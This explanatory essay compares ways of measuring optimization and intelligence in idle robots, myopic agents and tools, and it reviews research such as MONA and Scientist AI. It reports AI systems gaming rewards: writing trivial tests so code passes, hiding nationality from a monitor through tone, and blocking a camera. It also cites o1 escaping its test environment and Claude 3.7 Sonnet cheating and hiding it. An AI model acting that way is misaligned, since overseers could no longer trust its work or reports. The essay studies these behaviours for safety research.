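Someone who counts results could compare the day with the same day without the robot. In all four cases, the shelf would have looked the same without it, so the robot scores zero.

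On the remaining view, the evaluator reports capacity together with the share of it that the robot uses. Everitt and colleagues measure that share against a policy of random actions. Random moves would ruin a perfect shelf, so leaving it alone is best and earns the maximum score of 1. A robot that is waiting or standing by gets this score, but so would a broken one. On a messy shelf, an idle robot does no better than random moves on average, so it scores about 0, unless the evaluator counts a refusal as worse than a mess.

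| Why the robot is idle | Capacity | Result, compared with the same day without the robot | Share of capacity used, compared with random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off, messy shelf | 10 bits or none, depending on what the switch does | 0 | about 0 |
| Waiting, perfect shelf | 10 bits | 0 | 1 |
| Standing by, perfect shelf | 10 bits | 0 | 1 |
| Declining, messy shelf | 10 bits | 0 | about 0 |

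No column separates waiting from standing by, although an owner with a cat would pay more for the robot that stands by.

### A perfect shelf and a random one

Whether an idle system scores zero for results depends on the baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* allows the baseline to be what we expect if we don't act or if we take some default action.

The idle robot's score for the perfect shelf depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a random arrangement, the robot scores the full 10 bits. If the baseline is what would have happened anyway, the shelf was certain to be perfect, so the robot scores log₂(1), which is zero. The 10 bits are good evidence that somebody arranged the shelf at some point, perhaps the robot last week or the owner last year, but they are not evidence of what the robot did today.

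Now suppose that chance has just arranged the books and the robot leaves them as they are. The *k*th-best arrangement scores log₂(1,024/*k*) bits, or 10 − log₂(*k*). All 1,024 arrangements are equally likely, so the robot's average score is:

10 − (log₂1 + log₂2 + … + log₂1,024) ÷ 1,024 = 10 − 8.56 = 1.44 bits

The average isn't zero because no arrangement can score below zero, and every arrangement except the worst scores above zero. A random arrangement scores at least 1 bit half the time, at least 2 bits a quarter of the time, and at least *b* bits with a probability of about 2^(−*b*). The area under that curve is 1/ln 2, or about 1.443, and the average approaches this limit as the number of arrangements grows. The average is 0.5 bits for a shelf with one book, 1.09 for three books and 1.437 for ten.

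On Yudkowsky's measure, as mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel point out, an action scores zero only if it makes the worst outcome certain. Subtracting 1.44 bits from every system's average score would make doing nothing score zero, but it would also give −0.44 to a robot that always leaves the shelf in the 512th-best of 1,024 arrangements, even though that rank is slightly better than the average rank expected by chance.

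If the baseline is what would have happened without the robot, an idle robot scores exactly zero. But if the books would certainly have stayed where chance put them, the baseline probability of any better arrangement is zero. A robot that improves the shelf by turning a single book then scores infinitely many bits, the same as one that makes the shelf perfect. The baseline therefore has to include some uncertainty about what would have happened, and someone has to decide how much.

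### Removing the optimizer

Leaving only the robot out of the baseline also takes more knowledge than it seems to. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, makes this objection in *Meaning and Agency* (2023), using an example from Yudkowsky. A friend is driving you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can predict that you will arrive, even though you can't predict any of the turns.

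To measure your friend's optimization, you might compare it with a driver who turns at random at every junction. You can't use your own beliefs as that baseline, because you believe your friend will reach the airport whichever turns they take. You have to forget your friend's competence but remember the roads, the car and the airport. Demski suspects that any general procedure for doing this would need an "agency detector" to identify whose competence to forget. In that case, you could use the measure to confirm that a suspected agent is one, but not to find agents.

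A commenter replied that people do this kind of forgetting all the time. We judge a friend's competence by imagining what a typical person would do in the same situation. Demski agreed that this often works but doubted that anyone could state it mathematically without relying on a way to detect agents.

The problem is worse for idle systems, because an observer has no behaviour to go on. If a room contains a shelf of books, a robot, a lamp and a sleeping cat, and nothing moves all day, removing the robot, the lamp or the cat makes no difference to the books.

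Even when we know exactly what to remove, a system standing by can make the comparison misleading. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, describes such a case in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Filan is playing the board game Go well, and the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind the chair, ready to take over if Filan plays very bad moves or vanishes. Filan doesn't know Shin is there. Removing Filan would make Filan's side more likely to win, so by this test Filan is steering the game towards a loss. That is absurd, because Filan is choosing each move in order to win. Shin makes no difference to the game as long as Filan plays well enough.

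One reply is that if Filan only wanted Filan's side to win, playing on instead of letting Shin take over would be a failure. But Filan may want to win unaided, and by that standard removing Filan does make things worse. This reply works for a player who knows about Shin but, as the commenter who proposed it recognised, is less convincing for one who doesn't, because we then have to judge the moves by what the player believes.

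### Coming back after a disturbance

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint treats the robot and the shelf as one physical system. He defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from any state in a broad set, the *basin of attraction*, to a much smaller set of *target* states, even when something disturbs it along the way. Applying this definition doesn't require removing anything.

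One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusts the guess in whichever direction reduces the error. If somebody interrupts it and changes the current guess from 1.3 to 1.8, the program still reaches the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result after such an interruption. A satellite isn't an optimizing system in this sense, because it doesn't tend to return to its old orbit after something nudges it into a new one.

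Yudkowsky's measure depends on how improbable the final state is, while Flint looks at whether the system would still reach that state if something interfered. Flint illustrates the difference with a ball in a valley. A ball placed anywhere on the slopes rolls to the bottom, even if somebody moves or pushes it on the way, but a barrier across the slope would stop it.

Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. Suppose that this robot moves only if the ball gets stuck. As long as nothing blocks the ball, it follows exactly the same path with the robot as without it, and a comparison of the two gives the robot no credit. The difference shows up only in what would happen if something went wrong:

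| Disturbance | Ball alone | Ball with the robot standing by |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reaches the bottom | Reaches the bottom, and the robot stays still |
| Somebody moves the ball elsewhere in the valley | Reaches the bottom | Reaches the bottom, and the robot stays still |
| Somebody builds a barrier | Stops at the barrier | The robot lifts it over, and it reaches the bottom |
| A wire in the robot breaks | Does not apply | Reaches the bottom, unless there is also a barrier |
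| An error reverses the robot's goal | Does not apply | The robot carries the ball to the top |

Flint concludes that the system with the robot optimizes more strongly because it can overcome more kinds of disturbance, but the last two rows complicate this. Flint notes that the robot also adds many ways to break the system with a microscopic change, such as altering one bit of the robot's memory. A broken wire does little harm in this version because gravity still acts on the ball, but a reversed goal does a lot. The robot makes the system better at overcoming barriers but more vulnerable to faults in the robot's code, and the definition doesn't specify how to weigh these effects against each other.

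The same test distinguishes between the idle shelf robots that the three views couldn't separate. The test is to disturb the shelf, or work out what would happen if someone did. A robot that is standing by puts the books back, while one that is switched off or declining to act leaves them where they landed.

An idle system's score depends on how long we watch it. If a cat knocks a book over at noon, the robot that checks the shelf only in the morning won't have fixed it by evening but will have by the next afternoon. Flint suggests specifying a time limit because every closed system eventually runs down, but a limit is useful here too.

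We can also turn the test into a score by comparing the size of the target set with the size of the basin, as Flint proposes in a reply to a comment. In bits, a robot that could restore the perfect arrangement from any of the 1,024 possible ones scores log₂(1,024/1) = 10, even on a day when it touches nothing. When the robot is off, every arrangement stays as it is, so all 1,024 count as targets and the score is log₂(1,024/1,024) = 0. Flint likewise gives a rock in a box a degree of optimization of zero, because it stays wherever you move it.

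### A bottle cap and a robot without power

The bottle cap is a well-known test for definitions of optimization. Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), which credits the example to Demski, uses it to argue against defining a system as optimizing for something if there would be much less of that thing without the system. A bottle holds water far more reliably with a cap than without one, so by that definition the cap is optimizing for water in the bottle, though it is only a rigid object that somebody designed for the purpose.

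*The ground of optimization* rightly does not count a capped bottle of water as an optimizing system. The water starts inside and stays there, so the system's target set is no smaller than its basin of attraction. If somebody takes a molecule out of the bottle, it has no tendency to go back in. The cap is always preventing the water from escaping, but it isn't standing by in the way the robot is, because it can't correct a change that has already happened.

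This answer seems to depend on which states we include in the basin. A commenter objected that Flint gives no rule for the basin's size, and imagined a special cap that lets water molecules into the bottle but not out. In a sealed room, all the water would eventually end up inside. The ordinary cap fails Flint's test whether we count only states with the water already inside or include states with water anywhere in the room. The special cap fails on the first choice but passes on the second. This suggests that the basin should always include every state from which the system would reach its targets.

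A robot without power is harder to score. Because everything runs down, Flint suggests either setting a time limit or assuming an outside source of power. If we assume power, an unplugged robot that would guard the shelf if it had power gets the same 10 bits as a plugged-in one. If we don't, it gets zero. Flint also says that a system "dies" when something pushes it out of its basin, so unplugging the robot every evening would count as killing it, and plugging it back in every morning would count as reviving it.

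The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised this problem in a comment on Flint's essay. Flicking a switch is a tiny physical change, but it can turn a powerful optimizing system into one that does nothing. Ngo argued that to explain why the switch matters so much more than other tiny changes, we already need to know which part of the system does the optimizing. Demski's problem therefore returns, because although we no longer have to remove the robot, we still have to know that the switch belongs to the robot and not to the lamp.

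Ngo would rather define optimization by the computation a system performs, such as planning towards a goal. In a later review of the bottle-cap post, Filan wanted a similar definition that would let people tell whether a program is an optimizer without running it, but knew of none. Such a definition would be especially useful for an idle system, because an engineer could inspect the robot's code while it was switched off. *Defining optimization*, an overview by the research group Dovetail, also finds no accepted formal definition and lists the bottle cap among the difficult cases.

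### Which disturbances count

The central disagreement is whether to credit a system for disturbances it would have corrected if they had happened. If we do, we also have to decide which disturbances to include.

Someone who cares about results can include disturbances in proportion to how often they happen. Suppose a cat gets onto a perfect shelf on half of all days and leaves the books in a random arrangement. Without the robot, the chance that the shelf ends the day perfect is just over one half, so a perfect shelf is worth 1 bit. A robot that stands by to repair the damage gets that bit every day, even when the cat sleeps and the robot does nothing. A robot that is switched off also gets 1 bit on the days the cat sleeps, but it averages only 0.44 bits on the other days, so it averages 0.72 bits overall.

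The two robots have the same score on a quiet day. Only their averages over many days differ, by an amount that depends on how often the cat visits. If it visits once in a thousand days, the robot standing by averages about 0.001 bits. Flint's comparison of basin and target gives the same robot 10 bits whether the cat comes daily or never.

Each answer suits a different purpose. An owner who wants to know what the robot achieved this year should use the actual frequency of cats. Someone deciding whether to put the same robot in a house with six cats needs to know how it would respond to them, and its record in a quiet house is little help. Demski is suspicious of relying on disturbances that may never occur in practice. This suspicion is partly justified, because a commenter on *The ground of optimization* pointed out that anyone can enlarge the basin by adding irrelevant details. If the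 robot also resets ten meaningless switches in a cupboard, it can recover from 1,024 times as many states, and its score doubles from 10 bits to 20.

Counting disturbances still doesn't measure the capacity of a robot that declines to act, because Flint's definition describes what a system would do and this robot wouldn't do anything. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave the example of locking puppies in cages. Shah is capable of doing that but wouldn't, so nobody could discover the ability from Shah's behaviour.

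Shah suggested defining ability through tasks. An object can do a task if adding it to an environment produces an optimizing system with the right target, and the more varied the tasks it can do, the more general its intelligence. The object also needs some way to receive each task's goal. Flint observed that giving a robot a new goal changes part of its memory, so strictly speaking each task tests a slightly different robot. Flint proposed considering instead a rule that produces a suitable object for each goal. This restores the view of intelligence as a capacity, provided we can say what may change between goals without making it a different robot.

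### A high score for doing nothing

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure covers a vast range of environments, but a system's score depends on how much weight each environment gets. A *universal prior* is a set of positive weights, one for each environment, that add up to no more than 1. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless the programming language used to define the weights is restricted in some way.

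Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the bias can be. They proved that for any computable policy, and any margin greater than zero, some universal prior puts the policy's score within that margin of the highest score possible under the same prior. They mention "do nothing" as an example. (Their version of the measure gives less weight to later rewards and uses a slightly wider class of environments than Legg and Hutter's original.)

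For example, a policy of never acting might collect an average reward of 0.05 under ordinary weights. We can then add a trap, an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of environments until the agent first acts, and never gives any reward after that. We give the trap a hundred times the weight of all the other environments combined.

An agent that does nothing still scores 0.05, because it does equally well in the trap and in the ordinary mixture. An agent that acts immediately scores 0 in the trap and at most 1 elsewhere. Everything outside the trap now makes up only 1% of the total weight, so this agent's total score is at most about 0.01. An agent that stays still at first and acts later can beat the idle agent by at most about 0.01. The idle policy is therefore within about 0.01 of the highest possible score, and giving the trap more weight brings it closer.

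The theorem lets us choose the prior after we have chosen the policy. It doesn't imply that doing nothing scores well under every prior, or that its score is high in absolute terms. In this example, 0.05 is close to the highest score any policy can get.

Leike and Hutter also bias the scale in the opposite direction. They start with AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, and identify its first action. They then put nearly all the weight on an environment that gives no reward forever after that action and the maximum reward forever after any other. Under this weighting, AIXI scores close to 0, while any policy that starts with a different action scores close to 1. If only a fixed number of steps matter, a single prior can even make all policies tie, so that AIXI and an unplugged robot are equally intelligent.

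Leike and Hutter call the programming languages behind such priors "unnatural", and it would be reasonable to exclude them if we could say what makes a language natural. One suggestion is to require short translators in both directions between the language and some standard one. A language that rewards idleness can meet this requirement. With a margin of 0.01, a program written in the standard language needs at most 7 extra bits to run on the rigged one. Translating in the other direction mainly requires a description of the favoured policy and the margin, and doing nothing is one of the easiest policies to describe. The requirement also leaves open which language should be the standard.

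A bad prior can make an agent idle, as well as inflate an idle agent's score. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a prior that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on its computing time and program length, from taking any action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration can help when a bad prior keeps AIXI from learning to act well. But exploration changes the agent, and an evaluator must still decide which weights to use to score it.

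The owner of the shelf can choose which accidents matter to her and test the robot on those, without assigning weights to every computable environment. If the robot can restore the perfect arrangement only when at most one book is the wrong way up, it can recover from 11 arrangements (including the perfect one) and scores log₂(11), or 3.5 bits. If it can correct up to two books, it can recover from 56 arrangements and scores 5.8 bits. To score 10 bits, it must be able to correct all ten. A robot standing by can have any of these scores without moving. The score means little unless the owner also reports which accidents she counted.

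## How to score short-sighted systems and systems that are not agents

A *myopic system* chooses actions only for their results within a short horizon. Its score, like an idle robot's, depends on how many steps we count, and can range from perfect to very poor.

Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons. The left button gives 1 unit now and nothing later. The right button gives nothing now and 10 units one step later. An agent that looks only one step ahead presses the left button and gets 1 unit, which is the best possible result over one step but a tenth of the best result over two. Its score in bits falls from the maximum to zero, because a random press would do at least as well half the time over one step and every time over two.

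| Agent | Reward over one step | Bits over one step | Reward over two steps | Bits over two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 1 out of 1 | 1 | 1 out of 10 | 0 |
| Looks two steps ahead | 0 out of 1 | 0 | 10 out of 10 | 1 |

Looking further ahead doesn't always help. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead ends up with 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91. This would happen if one path gave rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and the other gave −1, 10 and −100. The first path has the higher total after one step, the second after two, and the first again after all three. Only an agent that looks all the way to the end can be sure of choosing the best path.

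### Planning ahead for the sake of the next step

An agent might press the left button because it can't work out that the right one leads to 10 units. Another might know this but press the left button because its goal covers only the next payment. Both agents behave the same way, so a score based on results will be the same for both.

We could tell the two agents apart by offering an immediate prize for naming the button that yields more over two steps. The agent that can plan will name the right-hand button, collect the prize and go back to pressing the left one, while the other agent can only guess. Someone who measures capacity would score the first agent higher because it could get the 10 units if its goal covered them.

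A system may even have to reason far ahead to do well on the next step. If a chess player earns a point whenever a grandmaster approves of a move, the reward comes at once, but choosing the move may mean thinking about the position twenty moves later. Similarly, language models are first trained to predict the next fragment of text. Working out the plot of a detective story helps a model predict the name that follows "the murderer was". Farquhar and colleagues point out that models trained this way write coherent paragraphs, although the training scores them one fragment at a time.

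This matters for proposals to make AI safer by making it short-sighted. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) mentions a proposal to limit a system's capacity by ensuring that it can plan only over a short horizon. Farquhar and colleagues instead shorten the horizon of the training objective, without limiting the system's capacity.

### Training on one step at a time

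Ordinary *reinforcement learning* gives an early action credit for the rewards that come after it. A system can therefore learn to press the right button, but it can also learn to cheat in several stages. *Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues call it *multi-step* when the reward depends on at least two actions together. For example, the first action may make the second harder to detect.

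Their method is called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". For each action, it replaces the usual quantity to maximize,

reward now + all later rewards,

with

reward now + the overseer's approval.

The overseer is the person or program that scores the action, and the approval is an estimate of how much the action will help later. An overseer who expects the right button to lead to 10 units can give 10 points of approval for pressing it. That button then scores 0 + 10 and the left one scores 1 + 0, so even an agent trained on single steps learns to press the right button. If the overseer can't foresee the benefit of the right button, the agent gets no approval for pressing it and learns to press the left one. This result could be good or bad, depending on where the 10 units would have come from.

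The researchers tested MONA on three tasks. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code. It earned rewards for correct tests and for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, it wrote a program that sorted the list. Its measured reward was lower than with ordinary training, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

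In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. With ordinary training, the model beat that limit, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably but writing that an English teacher with the same income and expenses had "very little disposable income". With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application made no difference to its score.

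In the third task, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both for twice the reward. The researchers could vary the horizon in this task, and as they lengthened it, agents went from failing the task, to doing it as intended, to blocking the camera. When the overseer's approval was less accurate, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

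MONA training also stopped agents that already cheated from doing so. An agent that had always blocked the camera pushed in a single box after the training. So the method doesn't work only by keeping agents from discovering the trick.

### What short-sightedness costs

The drawback is that an agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. The standard example is Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and realised only after the game that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. They prove that MONA doesn't reduce performance if the overseer has perfect foresight, and that if approval is based on an expert's expected results, the agent can do at least as well as that expert. They thought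 the AI systems of early 2025 probably didn't need the method, and proposed it for later systems whose strategies people might not understand.

In the grid experiments, the approval came from a calculated ideal solution, which nobody has for most real tasks. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with simple programs trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour. In the original data, agents given ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while agents trained with MONA never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. With Heath's learned overseer, the best agent still never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. This was a small pilot, mostly of single runs, and that agent had 1,536 steps of training, compared with about a million in the original. It may have avoided cheating only because it had hardly learned to do anything.

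MONA also can't stop cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. And the approval has to be a prediction. When the researchers instead based approval on what happened after another copy of the model read the loan summary, the agent learned to influence that copy through the summary's tone, and nationality affected the decisions again.

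A one-step training objective also doesn't guarantee a system with one-step goals. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if developers give a model a lasting "character" by other means, the model may pursue schemes that MONA never rewarded. To find a system's own horizon, we would have to test the finished system, for example with the two buttons.

The coding task shows that the choice of ranking matters as much as the horizon. The ordinary agent was the better optimizer when outcomes are ranked by the reward used in training, but the MONA agent was better when they are ranked by the quality of the code, which is what the researchers wanted.

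### Two ways to play tic-tac-toe

A system can also do well without considering the future at all, if someone has already done so for it. Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two tic-tac-toe players. One uses *minimax*, which uses the rules to work through the possible continuations of the game and picks the move with the best result against the opponent's best replies. The other looks up its move in a table that lists a good move for each position. The table needs at most 3⁹, or 19,683, entries, because each of the nine squares can be empty or hold a nought or a cross.

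The minimax player and the table make the same moves, so we can't distinguish them by looking at a record of their games. But suppose the rules are reversed, so that anyone who gets three in a row loses. Given the new rules, the minimax player still plays perfectly. The table still gives the moves for the old game, and Shah expects it to lose to "any opponent with half a brain". Shah concludes that the minimax player looks as if it is trying to win and the table does not, because assuming a goal of winning lets us predict what the minimax player will do in a new situation.

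The two players tie on a measure of results until the rules change. Their scores on a measure of capacity depend on whether the range of environments includes the reversed game. But the table's owner could add a second table for the new rules, and the players would tie again, so changing the rules distinguishes the players only if the table's maker didn't prepare for that change. Preparing is easy for tic-tac-toe, but chess has far too many positions to list, so a program that plays chess well from almost any position must compute at least some of its moves.

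A commenter suggested that making the table involved goal-directed behaviour, even if using it did not. Shah agreed that the moves must have been chosen to serve some goal, but said that the goal need not be inside the system. If the table's maker used the minimax program to fill it in, the optimization happened in the program's searches, before the game started, and the table records their results.

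### Whose optimization a tool's answer is

When we ask how much a tool optimizes, we may mean the work that went into making it, the work it does to produce one answer, or the effect of somebody acting on that answer.

| System | While people build or train it | While it produces an answer | When somebody acts on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Somebody works out all the best moves | It finds the right row | The player makes the move |
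| Minimax program | Somebody writes a short program | It searches the rest of the game | The player makes the move |
| Route planner | Engineers fit its forecasts to past traffic | It compares possible routes | The driver follows the route |
| Language model | Training adjusts its parameters to predict text | It may copy a phrase or work out a long plan | The reader uses the text, or a program carries out the plan |

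Suppose a route planner finds the fastest of 1,024 routes, which is worth 10 bits as a choice of route. If the driver stays at home, the planner has no effect on the journey. Now suppose the driver follows the route. Without the planner, a driver who knows the area might have picked at random from the fastest 64 routes, with a 1 in 64 chance of finding the best one. Compared with that baseline, the planner adds 6 bits, and the driver's own knowledge accounts for the other 4.

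Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps to explain the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool calculates which action would do best by some measure and displays the result. An agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. On Karnofsky's account, the two may calculate equally well and differ only in what they do with the result.

That step can cause harm when millions of people follow the tool's advice. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which quotes Karnofsky's account at length, describes drivers as becoming "appendages" of the tool. If Google Maps sends each driver down the route that is fastest for that driver, it can make traffic worse for everyone, even though it takes no action itself.

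The most important question about a tool is whether it selects its answers for being right or for their effect on the reader. In a discussion titled *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, someone imagines a system that has to get rid of a patient's disease as cheaply as possible. It predicts how the patient would react to various reports and chooses one so terrifying that the patient dies. One participant replies that a tool would find the best treatment first and decide separately how to present it.

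A system that aims only to be accurate can still steer events, because some predictions make themselves true. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The bank may survive if the forecaster announces that it will. Either forecast would be correct, so something other than accuracy has to determine which one the system makes, and so what happens to the bank. Bengio and colleagues would avoid this by asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

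The forecaster's horizon also matters. If it aims for accuracy over many years, it may do better by giving a poor forecast today that makes the world more predictable later, which is like pressing the right-hand button. A forecaster that aims only for accuracy on the present question has no reason to do this.

### Asking for an unlikely world

People can ask a predictor to forecast the real world or to continue a description of a hypothetical one. The amount of optimization that continuing the description requires can be completely unrelated to how unlikely the described world is, so improbability is not a reliable measure of it.

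Suppose we ask the predictor for a news report from a town where rainy and sunny days alternated for thirty days. If rain and sun are equally likely each day, the chance of that exact pattern is one in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. By the arithmetic of earlier sections, this is a 30-bit request. Yet the predictor hardly has to search, because it can write an ordinary report and fill in the weather. A request for next year's mathematics journal is much less improbable, since there will almost certainly be one, but to write its contents convincingly the predictor would have to prove new theorems.

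The bits in a request measure how unexpected the described world is, but they indicate little about how much work the predictor has to do. The number of bits also depends on what might have produced that world. Ten coins all showing heads are a one-in-1,024 coincidence if somebody tossed them, but no coincidence if somebody laid them out that way.

The predictor may draw the same conclusion about the weather. Suppose it starts with a one-in-a-billion chance that somebody secretly controls the town's weather and would certainly choose this pattern. After thirty alternating days, that explanation is about as likely as luck, and the predictor may start to describe a town with a weather controller. If the controller were equally likely to choose any of a thousand patterns, the chance that one exists would be only about one in a thousand after the same thirty days. An unlikely request may therefore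 bring a powerful agent into the predicted text even though nobody asked for one.

### The case for intelligence without goals

*What is the connection between the concepts of intelligence and optimization?* gives the example of *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data so far and gives simpler ones more weight. It would understand the world extremely well without steering the world toward any outcome. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest universal intelligence, adds a rule for choosing actions. In theory, then, understanding and acting are separate parts. But no computer can run either system, and a real predictor has to choose which explanations to spend its limited computing time on.

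Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about advanced AI for decades, expects very high ability to come from many systems that each provide a particular service. In this model, nobody needs to build a general agent that pursues its own goals. Drexler still takes worries about agents seriously, writing in a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* that "their importance is assumed, not debated".

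Bengio and colleagues propose a single powerful system called *Scientist AI*. One part produces theories that explain what people have observed, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. They argue that an AI system needs three things to be dangerous in the way they fear: intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and would act only by giving probabilities.

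Bengio and colleagues think such a system would have no goals because of how training scores it. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance of rain, and the score is the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 70% has an average score of 0.7 × log₂(0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3), or −0.88, while a forecast of 90% averages −1.10. The average is highest at 70%, so the system would lose points on average if it changed its forecast to influence someone. Now suppose the training counts rainy days twice. The best forecast becomes 1.4/1.7, or 82%, even though the evidence still supports 70%. Bengio and colleagues regard this extra weight as a preference, and therefore as a small step towards having a goal.

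They expect more computing power to make their system safer, because it would bring the answers closer to the single correct one. They also list three ways this could go wrong. A real neural network only approximates the best answer. If a question assumes something impossible, no answer is uniquely correct, so a hidden aim could determine which one the system gives. A user could also repeatedly ask what an agent would do to achieve some goal and have another program carry out each reply, and the combination would be an agent even if the question-answering system had no goals.

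Scientist AI is a research plan for trying to build intelligence without goals. The methods it relies on had worked only on small, specialised problems when Bengio and colleagues wrote, so the plan leaves open whether the result would be as capable as they hope.

### The case that tools turn into agents

Yudkowsky objects that solving a hard problem already involves optimization. A system that reliably designs good engines hits a very small target, as did whatever produced the Corolla. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI systems "tend to get more driven" as companies train them to be more effective, and that longer tasks require more initiative. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated on programming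 tasks and, according to users, hid it.

The first part of this is right about the work done within a single answer, but it doesn't follow that the system will try to get anyone to build the engine. The minimax player also searches for a very good move, yet does nothing to get anyone to play it. The examples of o1 and Claude are better evidence, but companies had trained both models to succeed at tasks. Bengio and colleagues would expect that kind of training to produce goals, which is why they want to avoid it.

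Gwern argues that tools will lose out to agents for two reasons. The first is economic. If a person's checks take half the time of each trade, making the trading program infinitely fast only doubles the speed of the whole process. To go any faster, the firm must remove the person. In chess, teams of people and computers used to beat computers alone, but by about 2007 they were increasingly losing because of the people's mistakes.

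Gwern's second reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose its own data, experiments and calculations will learn more from the same resources than one that can't. Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent is never worse than a tool, because an agent can always do nothing except answer questions. Gwern acknowledges that this assumes the agent has learned when to do nothing.

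Many of the "actions" on Gwern's list take place inside the computer, such as concentrating on one part of a picture or spending longer on a hard question. A system could do all of these to answer one question accurately, without any goal for the outside world. Experiments are harder to fit into a tool, because somebody has to carry them out. Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can work out which experiment would be most informative and leave scientists to run it. They thereby answer the point about intelligence, but partly concede the point about economics, because this approach is slower.

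A tool might even recommend that it be made an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the job than anything else its owner has, so the best plan may be to let the AI carry out the work. The tool could recommend this plan without any desire for power, simply by answering the question honestly.

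Intelligence without goals could be unstable because strong predictors develop goals of their own, or because people keep turning them into agents. The evidence for the second is already strong, since companies have spent years turning language models into agents and customers wanted them to. But this doesn't show that a predictor would have developed goals if people had left it alone.

To find out, researchers could train a series of increasingly powerful predictors, scoring them only for accuracy on records that their answers can't affect. They could then ask about facts already settled, such as whether a certain bridge has a crack. For a random half of the questions, they would tell the predictor that an engineer will act on its answer, and for the rest, that a computer will delete it unread. A system that aims only to be accurate should give the same probability either way. If more powerful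 predictors changed their answers more when told that someone would use them, that would support Yudkowsky. If their answers stayed the same and they solved problems as hard as those that agents solve, Drexler and Bengio would be right that high intelligence doesn't need goals. If the answers stayed the same but the predictors fell further and further behind agents with the same computing power, that would support Gwern's claim about intelligence.

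The predictors would have to believe what the researchers told them, which is harder to ensure with systems that can recognise a test. They would also have to be good at judging bridges, since even a lookup table of old inspection reports would give the same answer whether or not anyone was going to read it.

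## Capability as a proxy for danger

AI companies and regulators have to decide how carefully to handle a system before anyone knows what it will try to do, so many of their rules depend on what it can do. If a model is good enough at biology or hacking, its developer must add protections, even if the model has never misused those skills.

The argument for such rules is that a system's capacity limits how much harm it can deliberately do. A model that knows no chemistry can't help anyone make a nerve agent, even if it never refuses a request. Propensity is a poor basis for a rule because a prompt, a little further training or a new user can change it quickly. Capacity is also supposed to be easier to bound. If a model fails every hard task that skilled evaluators give it, its developer has some reason to think it can't do anything harder. So rules should take effect when a model reaches a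 certain level of capability, without waiting for it to misbehave.

When companies test their own models, they assume that propensities are easy to change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a test of how well models can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" variant, which had less safety training. It did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. The variant's results give some idea of what a user could get from the ordinary version by removing that version's inclination to refuse.

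The argument is strongest for models whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer can't stop people from retraining them. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer keeps some control over its tendencies, so evidence about those tendencies is more useful.

### Thresholds in use

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has reached the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. To reach CB-2, it would have to replace the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new weapons. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model had reached CB-1 but, with some uncertainty, not CB-2.

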